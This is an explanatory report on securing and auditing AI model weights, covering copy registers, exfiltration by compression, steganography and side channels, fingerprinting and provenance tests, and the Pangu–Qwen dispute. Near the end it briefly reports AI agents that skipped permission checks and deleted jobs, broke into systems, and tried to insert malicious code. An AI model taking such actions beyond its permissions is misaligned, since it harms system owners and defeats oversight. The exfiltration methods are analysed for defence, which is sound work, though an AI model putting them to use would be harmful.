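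In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that governments decide how much uncertainty they will accept, so better detection wouldn't settle the matter. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither country based its number on seismology, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Daley expects similar disputes over AI. Governments will restrict inspections to protect commercial and military secrets, which will leave more doubt about hidden sites and lead the other side to demand more access.

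Time also limits what a search can achieve. At Colossus 1, just over four months passed between the first visible road and 100,000 working H100-equivalents. At 50% utilisation, that many H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in another 23 days. An auditor would have had about five months to notice the site, confirm what it was and get inspectors inside before such a run finished. Daley points out that detection after someone has trained and copied the model still provides information, but comes too late to serve as a warning.

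## Keeping an inventory of weights and noticing when a copy leaves

Someone running a hidden data centre has to buy, ship and power thousands of chips, but an unauthorised copy of a finished model can be a single file on a disk. Making the copy removes nothing from the original, so the IAEA's equation for missing material can't reveal it. If a developer registers 40 copies of a model in January and an inspector finds all 40 in December, the equation gives zero even if somebody made a forty-first in June.

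An auditor has to account for events instead of quantities: the creation of each copy, its transfer to another machine, its decryption and its deletion. Every copy should trace back to an approved event, and someone should be able to explain every full read of the file. Suppose a developer starts 500 servers in a month and each loads a 1-terabyte model once. The storage system should then record 500 full reads. An extra read would add only 0.2% to the volume of data, which could pass for measurement error, but the log would show 501 reads instead of 500. Servers also reload the model after crashes, so the log has to tie each read to a particular machine and restart.

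Deletion is the hardest event to verify, because a custodian can show that a file is no longer on a disk but can't show that nobody copied it first. A register should therefore keep its entries for deleted copies, including the names of everyone who had access to those copies.

### Where the legitimate copies are

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, gives the most detailed recommendations. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, which defines five levels of security. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers, and level 5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

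At level 2, RAND still allows for untracked copies inside the developer's network, because researchers may copy weights to another server to work on them. The developer must either block copies that break its security rules or search for them regularly. At level 3, the weights stay in a few central locations and researchers can't make copies on their own. A thief needs only one copy, so security elsewhere doesn't make up for a badly protected one.

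| Place | Why a copy is there | Main difficulty for a register |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Checkpoints saved during the run | Many versions, the later ones nearly as capable as the finished model |
| Research servers | Experiments and fine-tuning | Researchers make copies informally |
| Inference servers | Answering customers' requests | The number changes with demand |
| Cloud partners | Training or serving on rented machines | Another company controls the building and hardware |
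| Backups | Recovery after a failure | They can outlast the original |
| Outside evaluators | Testing, if they receive the weights and not just remote access | The copy is outside the developer's network |
| Customers' own hardware | Private or offline use | The developer may not see the access logs |

A 60-day training run that saves a checkpoint every four hours produces 360 of them. Unless the developer deletes most of them, these checkpoints could easily outnumber the copies of the finished model.

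A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that however good a developer's own security is, its weights are at most as secure as the cloud companies that host them. According to the post, Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to withstand corporate spies at those companies and probably couldn't.

### What a register would record

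A usable register would have one entry for each copy, listing the file's hash, location and encryption key, a named custodian, the people who approved the copy and a link to the access log.

The hash lets an inspector confirm that a file is identical to the one in the register. But any change to the file produces an unrelated hash, so the match fails if someone changes one parameter in a trillion, converts the weights from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, or saves them in another format, even if the model behaves almost identically. A scan for known hashes will therefore find only exact copies. An auditor can identify altered copies only by comparing the models themselves.

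Encryption leaves the auditor fewer events to watch. A thief can't use an encrypted file without its key, so the auditor can concentrate on which people and machines receive keys. At level 4, RAND recommends "confidential computing", in which the key never leaves a protected part of the hardware and the only code that can run there outputs only the model's answers. In 2024 RAND considered this technology immature for AI chips, and existing versions didn't protect against someone with physical access.

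The access log needs protection too. At level 2, RAND recommends a log that allows new entries but no edits, and at level 4, one-way hardware links to a separate network. The log is also useful only if it covers everyone. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't log. The employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because of the deletion, and there would have been no damage to notice if the agent had copied a file instead.

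The log is easier to check when fewer people can copy the weights. At level 3, RAND would let 20 people make copies, and several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each copy. Another 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 100 could run code on them in an environment that limits its output. Some of the experts thought weights could never be secure unless developers cut access to a few dozen people at most, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable.

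Spot checks are much weaker for finding unregistered copies of weights than for checking declared training work, where hiding a large run means falsifying hundreds of records. If 1% of a developer's 10,000 disks held an unregistered copy, inspecting 300 disks at random would find at least one copy with 95% probability. If only one disk held a copy, the probability would be 3%. The auditor therefore needs software that scans every disk, and even that can miss a copy someone has encrypted with their own key.

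### How long a transfer takes

The size of the weights gives the defender some time:

transfer time = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ transfer rate

A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each is 8 trillion bits, which takes about 2.2 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second.

| Transfer rate | 1 trillion parameters, 8-bit | 1 trillion parameters, compressed to 1 bit | 70 billion parameters, 8-bit |
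|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 10 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 12 days | 6.5 days |
| 5 kilobits per second | 51 years | 6.3 years | 3.5 years |

The middle column matters because a thief can compress the weights further than a developer, who needs the compressed model to run efficiently, would. The thief can restore the model later with some additional training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then retrained it on a billion tokens. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

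A 7-billion-parameter model did much worse, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, although it was retrained on only 50 million tokens. Brown and colleagues suggest that 100-fold or greater compression may be possible for larger models. They base this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals in a 70-billion-parameter model, but they didn't fully test that model after compression.

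In 2024, RAND recommended setting traffic limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is, because a thief might need only 4 bits per parameter, or only a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

At level 4, RAND recommends that hardware cap all data leaving a protected site each year at a small fraction of the weights' size, for example 5%. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 137 megabytes a day, or about 13 kilobits per second. A large public service needs far more. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example with about 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, roughly 7,300 times that limit. This helps explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about traffic limits, which some considered incredibly useful and others considered both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate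 use.

Data limits for individual researchers are easier to work under, but the group's combined allowance must also be limited. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could take 1 gigabyte a month out of a secure environment, with a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts. Removing a 1-terabyte model through one account would take 83 years. An attacker who controlled all 50 would need 20 months, or two months if the model could be compressed tenfold.

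Alarms should also measure total traffic across machines. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a different ten-thousandth of the model from each. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 100 megabytes per server, which might not look unusual on any one of them. If each server sent data at 100 megabits per second, the whole theft would take eight seconds, so only an automatic limit could stop it.

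A more patient attacker could use steganography, hiding the weights in the model's ordinary answers, for example by encoding bits in the choice of words. Brown and colleagues estimate how long this would take for a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit parameters, roughly what they assume for GPT-4. The times below assume that the attacker controls 200,000 user accounts and can use a tenth of each answer's bits, which are the upper limits in their estimate.

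| What each account receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Whether the longer transfers succeed depends mostly on how good the alarms are. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, so even the 118-day theft would succeed 89% of the time. If the daily chance were 2%, that theft would succeed only 9% of the time, but stealing weights compressed 32-fold, which takes 3.7 days, would still succeed 93% of the time. Their experiments don't support that much compression, since the small model's MMLU score fell by eight points at a slightly milder setting.

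Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the answers themselves. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software chooses one using random numbers generated from a known starting value, the seed. A separate, trusted server can repeat the calculation with the same seed to see which token the software should have chosen. An attacker who hides a message in the answers must sometimes choose different tokens. Rounding differences still leave the attacker some room to avoid detection, as they do in the replays that Cankaya and colleagues propose.

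In tests on an open model with 30 billion parameters, less than 0.5% of the traffic could still carry hidden data. In one example, this would extend the theft of a 1-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. Checking an answer takes less time than generating it, because the server can process the whole text at once. But the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading ones, and the method covers only data hidden in the choice of tokens.

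RAND also recommends alarms for unusual behaviour, such as long connections, sudden increases in the number of users, or output that no person could read. Another option is a decoy, a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when anyone opens it. The decoy would sit on a server that nobody has a reason to use, so it would produce few false alarms. However, RAND reports that many experts think decoys don't work.

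### Marking each recipient's copy

A developer that gives out several copies can make each slightly different, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains the idea with films sent to reviewers before release. The distributor makes small edits to particular scenes, in a different combination for each reviewer. When model weights are marked this way, the register needs a separate hash for each copy.

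Brown and colleagues embedded a 128-bit code in the weights, which is long enough to record when and where a copy was made. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second on an A100. The full code was still readable after fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, but they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove it. The hypothetical thief they consider retrains a compressed model on a billion tokens, about 800 times as many. It isn't clear whether the code would survive both the compression and the retraining.

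*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that recipients can also work together, averaging the weights of their copies to produce a model whose mark doesn't reliably match any of theirs. As a defence, it proposes making the copies differ so that an averaged model doesn't work properly.

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) uses secret questions to which a marked copy gives a distinctive answer. If every recipient's questions were unique, two recipients could compare their copies' answers and refuse to reply whenever they differed. Assigning each question to a random subset of recipients addresses this. If there are 1,000 questions and each copy has a random half of them, two colluders will share about 250. Their copies agree on these, so the colluders won't know to refuse. Both colluders' copies give all 250 distinctive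 answers, while an innocent recipient's copy would give only about 125 of them.

No marking scheme can guarantee to identify everyone involved in a leak, because a group can leak one member's copy unchanged. A mark also identifies only the copy, so if 20 employees had access to it, investigators still need the access log.

### What traffic limits can't catch

One trillion 8-bit parameters take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. An employee can carry that drive out without sending anything over the network. Brown and colleagues explicitly exclude such insiders from their analysis. RAND's main recommendation against them is to stop even authorised staff from reading the weights directly, so that they can use the model but have no file to copy. It also recommends banning personal devices, searching the premises, and doing any direct work with weights in a room with no outside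 connections.

Data can also leave a building without using its network cables. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) collects laboratory demonstrations of this. In one, ordinary memory chips sent 100 kilobits per second by radio through 15 centimetres of concrete. Sending a 70-billion-parameter model at that rate would take 65 days. In another, purpose-built equipment used sound to send 17 megabits per second through 6 centimetres of steel. At that rate, sending the same model would take nine hours.

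The paper's author expects that metal enclosures, jammers and surprise inspections could limit all such channels to a few kilobits per second, for less than 1% of the cost of the chips. The author based this conclusion on three weeks of reading, and nobody has tested the full design. It also depends on guards preventing unauthorised physical access.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that an attacker can recover approximate weights or design details without copying a file, by sending a model many queries. Brown and colleagues note that earlier researchers recovered one model's exact final layer this way. A hash register can't prevent this, though query limits can help. A register also can't protect the know-how that went into a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues,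 2026), points out that developers can keep weights on a few secure servers, while ideas exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

Most of these controls also belong to the developer. They protect it from thieves, but an auditor who suspects the developer of secretly passing on a copy would need an independent record of outgoing traffic, such as one produced by the hashing device that Cankaya and colleagues designed.

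### What developers report doing

Anthropic announced limits on outgoing traffic in May 2025, when it activated the protections of its AI Safety Level 3 standard. It said its systems could block suspicious traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft, and that it expected to tighten the limits over time. Setting the limits had also forced the company to learn how data left its internal systems, information any register needs. Anthropic's accompanying report lists controls on software changes and employees' devices, and a requirement that two people authorise sensitive actions. It describes the measures as protection against non-state attackers.

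By August 2026 Anthropic's list had grown to ten controls, according to ai.rud.is. Besides traffic limits and two-person approval for access to weights, they include restrictions on where weights can be stored in the cloud, hourly logins for privileged accounts, and central monitoring for unusual activity. These correspond closely to RAND's recommendations. But Anthropic redacted the caveats for six of the ten without identifying which, so outsiders can't tell whether, for example, the traffic limits cover every server.

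Anthropic says its protections don't cover sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown software flaws, and that no leading developer can currently stop such attackers. It expects theft to become more attractive as customer checks and other safeguards make it harder to misuse a model through legitimate access. It also expects more opportunities for theft as it adds computing sites from providers whose security varies.

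Google DeepMind's paper recommends logging, detecting attempts to remove weights, and finding and correcting improper storage. These are proposals for protecting future systems, not a description of what Google has installed.

### Known losses

According to RAND, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly by 2024. RAND cited news reports about Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. An earlier leak involved NovelAI, a smaller company whose models generate text and images.

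| Case | How the copy got out | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | An intruder entered the company's code repositories | The files circulated online and NovelAI confirmed a breach |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Meta had given the weights to approved researchers, and a copy leaked | A download link appeared on the forum 4chan |
| Mistral's "Miqu", January 2024 | An employee of an early-access customer leaked it | An anonymous user posted it on Hugging Face, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed its origin |

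In all three cases, the public learned of the loss because someone posted the files. A thief who used a copy privately would leave no such evidence. Two of the leaks began with copies that the developer had given to outsiders, whose machines its traffic alarms couldn't cover. The posted version of Miqu was compressed, so a search for the original file's hash would have missed it. Mistral's chief executive said the copy had a watermark, but didn't say whether the watermark had led the company to the employee.

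An outside tip also revealed an access breach at Anthropic in April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. The route had been open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and according to ai.rud.is, the contractors never reached the weights, so they had no copy of the model.

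Other incidents in 2026 involved AI agents acting without permission. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during evaluations, and a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions that the institute recorded. The most serious was an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project, according to ai.rud.is. These were attacks on other people's systems, and none is known to have been a theft of model weights. The lack of a reported theft is weak evidence that none occurred, because a developer may not notice one and may have no duty to report it.

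## Testing whether a model is a copy of another

A hash identifies only exact copies. To recognise a copy that someone has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, the auditor needs a fingerprint, a measurable property that modified copies keep and independently trained models lack.

Models can also resemble each other for innocent reasons. An auditor starts from the null hypothesis that the two models were trained independently and calculates a p-value, the probability that independent models would resemble each other at least this much. An auditor who flags every model with a p-value below 1% will wrongly flag 1% of independent models. That might be acceptable when testing a single suspected copy, but comparing a developer's model with a million models on the internet would produce about 10,000 false alarms. A threshold of 10⁻⁸ would reduce the expected number to 0.01.

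Many published fingerprints provide only a similarity score, so the auditor still has to find out how often independently trained models score as high. The choice of test also depends on access, because the strongest tests need both models' weights and outsiders can usually only query a closed model.

### Comparing the weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn the similarity between two sets of weights into a p-value. It counts two models as independent if each started training from separately drawn random weights, even if both were trained on the same data or one was trained on the other's outputs.

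Their test relies on the arbitrary order of a model's "hidden units". Each layer of a language model has thousands of these units, and each unit combines the layer's inputs into one number. Moving a unit to another position, along with all its connections, doesn't change the model's output. Standard training methods also treat all positions alike, so a shuffled version of a model is exactly as likely to come out of training as the original. The test has four steps:

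1. Measure the similarity between the weights of model A and model B.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of model A at random and measure the similarity again.
3. Repeat the shuffle until there are 99 shuffled results.
4. Rank the original result among all 100.

If the models are independent, the original order of the units has a 1% chance of giving the best match. If B is a fine-tuned copy of A, its units are still in A's order, so every shuffle makes the match worse.

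With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 0.01, and reaching 10⁻⁸ would take about 100 million shuffles. Zhu and colleagues therefore also use a faster version, which pairs each unit of A with a similar unit of B and checks whether the pairs are in the same order. If B is a copy of A, the first unit pairs with the first, the second with the second, and so on, but if the models are independent, the pairing is random. With 10,000 units, independent models typically have a rank correlation of about 0.01 in either direction, so a correlation of 0.06 would have a p-value of about 10⁻⁹. A standard formula combines the p-values from all the layers.

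The false-alarm rate is exact if one of the models started from random weights and its training treated all units alike. The test requires no assumptions about how the other model was trained, so a developer doesn't have to trust the suspect's account of its training.

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 public models with the same design as the 7-billion-parameter Llama, which form 210 pairs. The faster version of the tests gave negligible p-values for all 69 related pairs. These included the pair of Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model derived from Llama 2 by training on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. When they compared Llama 2 with four independent models, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.88.

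These tests no longer work if someone has rearranged the copy's hidden units, but Zhu and colleagues' second test still does. In many current models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming connections, which have to stay together for the model to work. The test pairs up the two models' units twice, once using each set, and checks whether the pairings agree, as they do in a copy. It also works on models with different designs and can show which parts they share. For example, it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B each layer of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B came from.

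This second test has no mathematical guarantee. Its results for the 141 independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be, but 141 pairs are too few to confirm a very low false-alarm rate. Even if none of them had triggered an alarm, the true rate could be as high as 2%, at 95% confidence.

Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data, but with different starting weights and in a different order. At four points in training, the second test gave 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. This steady fall may be chance, because the exact tests showed no such trend. But training stopped at 18 billion tokens, so it would be useful to check with a longer run.

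A tiny p-value shows that two models share an ancestor but doesn't show which came first. Two models that different companies fine-tuned from the same public model would also produce a tiny p-value, so an auditor has to compare both with likely public ancestors. Zhu and colleagues' test also links Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, to Meta's Llama 2 70B. Meta had released Llama 2's weights publicly, so the link shows which model Mistral started from and isn't evidence of theft from Meta.

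### Comparing internal representations

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, compare what happens inside two models when they process the same text. They feed both models the same 200 statements and record the activations, the numbers that one layer produces for each statement. For each model, they calculate how similar every pair of statements is according to these activations, which gives a table of 200 by 200 similarities. The final score compares the two tables:

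score = overlap(A, B) ÷ √(overlap(A, A) × overlap(B, B))

It runs from 0 to 1. It doesn't depend on the order or number of units, so the method can compare a model with a pruned version, made smaller by removing parameters or whole units.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method alongside two older ones, mainly on versions of Llama 2 7B. One older method lines up all the weights and compares them directly. The other takes weights from the last two layers and compares combinations of them that stay the same under certain rearrangements.

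| Change | Direct comparison | Combined weights | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on 370 million tokens | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned on 1.8 billion tokens | 0.025 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned on 700 billion tokens | 0.010 | 0.226 | 0.996 |
| Pruned to 1.3 billion parameters, then retrained | 0 | 0.351 | 0.968 |
| Individual weights pruned | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.999 |
| Merged with other models by combining weights (not Llama 2) | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.937 |
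| Units reordered | 0 | 0.192 | 1.000 |

Direct comparison of weights fails abruptly between 370 million and 1.8 billion tokens of fine-tuning, though the amount of training may not be the cause. The method treats each model as one long list of numbers, so adding a single word to the vocabulary shifts most of the list and makes the comparison pair unrelated numbers. Zhu and colleagues found that even simple distances between weights become reliable once the shuffling test converts them into p-values.

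Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, seems to cause REEF few problems. The derived models tested by Zhang and colleagues, which included a 4-bit version of Llama 2, had an average score of 0.96 across all layers, compared with 0.24 for unrelated models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), which proposes a competing method, also reports fairly high REEF scores after quantisation. It confirms that direct comparison is nearly useless after structural pruning.

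REEF's results for merged models need more caution. In "distribution merging", a developer trains one model to imitate the combined output probabilities of several others. One such model, FuseLLM, uses Llama 2's weights and imitates OpenLLaMA and MPT. REEF scored 0.67 and 0.62 for these two, which Zhang and colleagues count as successful detections. For an auditor looking for copied weights, they would be false alarms, because FuseLLM contains neither model's weights. The three scores for another merged model, FuseChat, match those for three pruned models in the same table to four decimal places, so they may be a typing error.

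*Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested REEF on a harder task, picking the parent of each of 22 models from a list that included the parent's close relatives. REEF ranked the true parent first in 15 cases and in the top three in 21. With so few cases, the true rate at which it ranks the parent first could be anywhere from about 47% to 84%.

The same comparison gives REEF an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. An AUC of 0.95 sounds excellent, but it can hide a weak test. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, an auditor would have to accept these trade-offs:

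| False-alarm rate | Copies detected |
|---|---|
| 5% | 75% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 22% |

REEF could therefore help to choose which models to examine more closely, but an accusation would need a test with a known false-alarm rate.

Other researchers looked for properties of the weights that stay the same when the units change order. *SELF* (2025) uses singular values and eigenvalues, which summarise how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. It identified all six fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B in its test, including some that older weight comparisons missed. It reused published results for the older methods instead of rerunning them, so the agreement with earlier work isn't independent confirmation.

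### Planted identifiers and typical behaviour

An auditor who can only query a suspect model can still look for planted identifiers, such as the secret questions developers can use to mark each recipient's copy. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes two earlier schemes. One uses eight questions made of random characters and counts the model as marked if at least one produces the secret reply. The other uses 1,024 ordinary questions with slightly wrong answers, such as "Deutsch" for Germany's official language.

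The false-alarm rate depends on how likely an unmarked model is to give the secret answer. That chance is practically zero for a long random string, but higher for "Deutsch", which an ordinary model might occasionally give. If an unmarked model had a 1% chance of giving the expected answer to each of the 1,024 questions, it would match about ten on average, and rarely more than 20. A model that matched 50 would be very unlikely to be unmarked, provided the questions are independent.

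It is harder to summarise how long these marks last, because researchers test them under different conditions. *EverTracer* (2025) pruned 5% or 20% of the marked models' parameters, depending on the pruning method, while Zhang and colleagues pruned up to 90% in their tests of REEF. In *EverTracer*'s comparison, some older schemes fell to a 0% success rate after further fine-tuning. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) varied the marked model's share of a merged model from 10% to 90%. This is more informative than testing a single mixture, because a merged model can contain a lot or very little of the original.

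*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2025) describes a test that works even if the developer planted no identifier in the model before it leaked. The test uses prompts at which the original model strongly prefers one word over another. Models derived from the original tend to keep these preferences, even after fine-tuning or quantisation. If an unrelated model would agree with the original on each prompt half of the time, a suspect model that agreed on 80 out of 100 prompts would give a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. But models trained on similar text may share preferences and so agree more than half of the time, in which case the true p-value would be higher.

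### Using the order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a query test that avoids this problem. Language models remember passages from late in their training slightly better than earlier ones. Most developers shuffle their training data at random, so only this training run could have left a trace of its particular order.

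The developer takes a sample of its training passages and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one. It then calculates the correlation between these probabilities and the passages' positions in the training order. An independent model might have been trained on the same passages, but its probabilities can't depend on the order in which the developer's software shuffled them. Any correlation would therefore be due to chance, so the developer can calculate an exact p-value.

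The correlation is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. A correlation of 0.01 is only one standard error with 10,000 passages, which could easily be chance, but ten standard errors with a million. Some passages are easier to predict than others, whatever the training order. Subtracting the probabilities that an unrelated model gives to the same passages removes much of this variation and reduces the number of queries needed about tenfold.

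Kuditipudi and colleagues tested about 40 models that others had fine-tuned from two open families, Pythia and OLMo, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Some were made by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned versions. The test gave a p-value of roughly 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six models, so it detected about 85% of them at a false-alarm rate of one in 100 million. Three of the weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

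The trace was also still detectable after long further training. One OLMo model had trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first pass through the data. Testing for the order of that first pass still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, although the test needed 64 million tokens of queries. For one Pythia model, the results suggest (with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰) that it trained on a different version of the dataset from the one its developers listed.

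Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested whether text alone, such as posts from a social media account, could show that a model is a copy. Their simpler method needed several hundred thousand tokens. Another method repeats the last part of the original model's training several times with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the text fits the original model better than the retrained versions. With a 7-billion-parameter model and 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was about 0.001. This could support other evidence against one account, but a search through thousands of accounts would produce false alarms.

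The query test and the text tests require the original training data in its original order, which developers are often reluctant to disclose. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing the order of only some of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. An outside auditor would also need to know that the developer hadn't invented an order to fit the suspect model's probabilities. The auditor could rule that out if the developer had deposited a hash of the order before the suspect model appeared. Depositing a hash in advance would also help with planted questions.

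Two benchmarks compare query-only methods on models that developers have changed in different ways. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) uses 149 versions of seven base models, and *Stemma* (2026) uses seven groups of eight models, with similar but unrelated Qwen models as difficult cases. Both benchmarks count distilled models as variants that a method should recognise, although Zhu and colleagues would count them as independent. An auditor using a method that does well on either benchmark could therefore still be unable to determine whether anyone copied the weights. Neither benchmark includes base models above 14 billion parameters.

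### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

A similarity score means little without a false-alarm rate, as a dispute in July 2025 illustrates. On 30 June, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later, the anonymous account HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub that accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B.

HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between the distributions of the two models' attention parameters, the weights a model uses to compare tokens. It also pointed to a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". The paper's author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, according to zhangxinyue (2025) in the Chinese outlet TMTPost. The paper later disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder notes that an archived copy remains.

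Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab acknowledged using other open-source code. That could explain the copyright notice, since open-source licences commonly require reused code to keep such notices. The notice is evidence about the code, which is separate from the weights.

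The correlation of 0.927 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares the overall distributions of the parameters, and many different sets of weights can have the same distribution. If the comparison uses one or a few numbers per layer, it also has only a few dozen data points for each type of parameter. Two unrelated models could correlate strongly if, for example, the spread of the parameters rose steadily from the first layer to the last in both.

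HonestAGI would have had to show how often pairs of independently trained models reach a correlation of 0.927. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% do would have taken about 300 independent pairs, none with a correlation that high. The pairs should include models with similar designs and training methods, because these are the most likely to look alike by chance.

Since both companies had published their weights, anyone could have run a stronger test. Zhu and colleagues' second test works on models with different designs and can compare every layer of one with every layer of the other. If each model had 50 layers, there would be 2,500 comparisons, and the smallest p-value would be around 0.0004 by chance. A layer that Huawei had copied and trained further should give a value many orders of magnitude smaller. Pangu's division into experts would complicate the test because the auditor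 would have to compare each expert separately.

Huawei could also have settled the question with its training records. A model that starts from random numbers can barely predict text at its first checkpoint, while one that starts from Qwen predicts it well from the start. A developer could fake a convincing first checkpoint afterwards, so an auditor would need to re-run randomly chosen segments of the training run and confirm that the checkpoints lead to the published weights.

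Even proof of copying wouldn't have shown that Huawei stole anything, because Alibaba had released Qwen's weights for others to use. The dispute was about credit, licence terms and whether Huawei had told the truth. Some of the reporting also came from an interested party, the South China Morning Post, which discloses in *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags* that Alibaba owns it.

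### Distillation is not copying

Distillation lets developers reproduce much of a model's behaviour by training a new model on the original's answers, without access to its weights. The new model has its own initial weights and often a different design, so it isn't an untracked copy, and an inventory of weights would have no record of it.

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese developers of distilling US companies' models on an industrial scale. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* quotes the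 advisory's main claim, that the companies extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies believe the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation.

The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. They object to companies extracting restricted capabilities and disguising their requests. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* describes systems that spread millions of requests across different accounts and platforms. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies consider distillation the "critical core" of how these companies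 develop models.

American developers had made similar accusations in February. According to Just Security, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Evidence like this comes from a company's own customer logs, so an outside auditor would need access to those logs to verify the count and see what connected the accounts to the accused companies.

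The alleged volume of text is far too small to contain the models themselves. Ten billion tokens take up about 40 gigabytes, while a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Ten billion tokens is also less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3. But a small amount of well-chosen text can make a large difference late in training, so distillation may still have been important to the companies' models.

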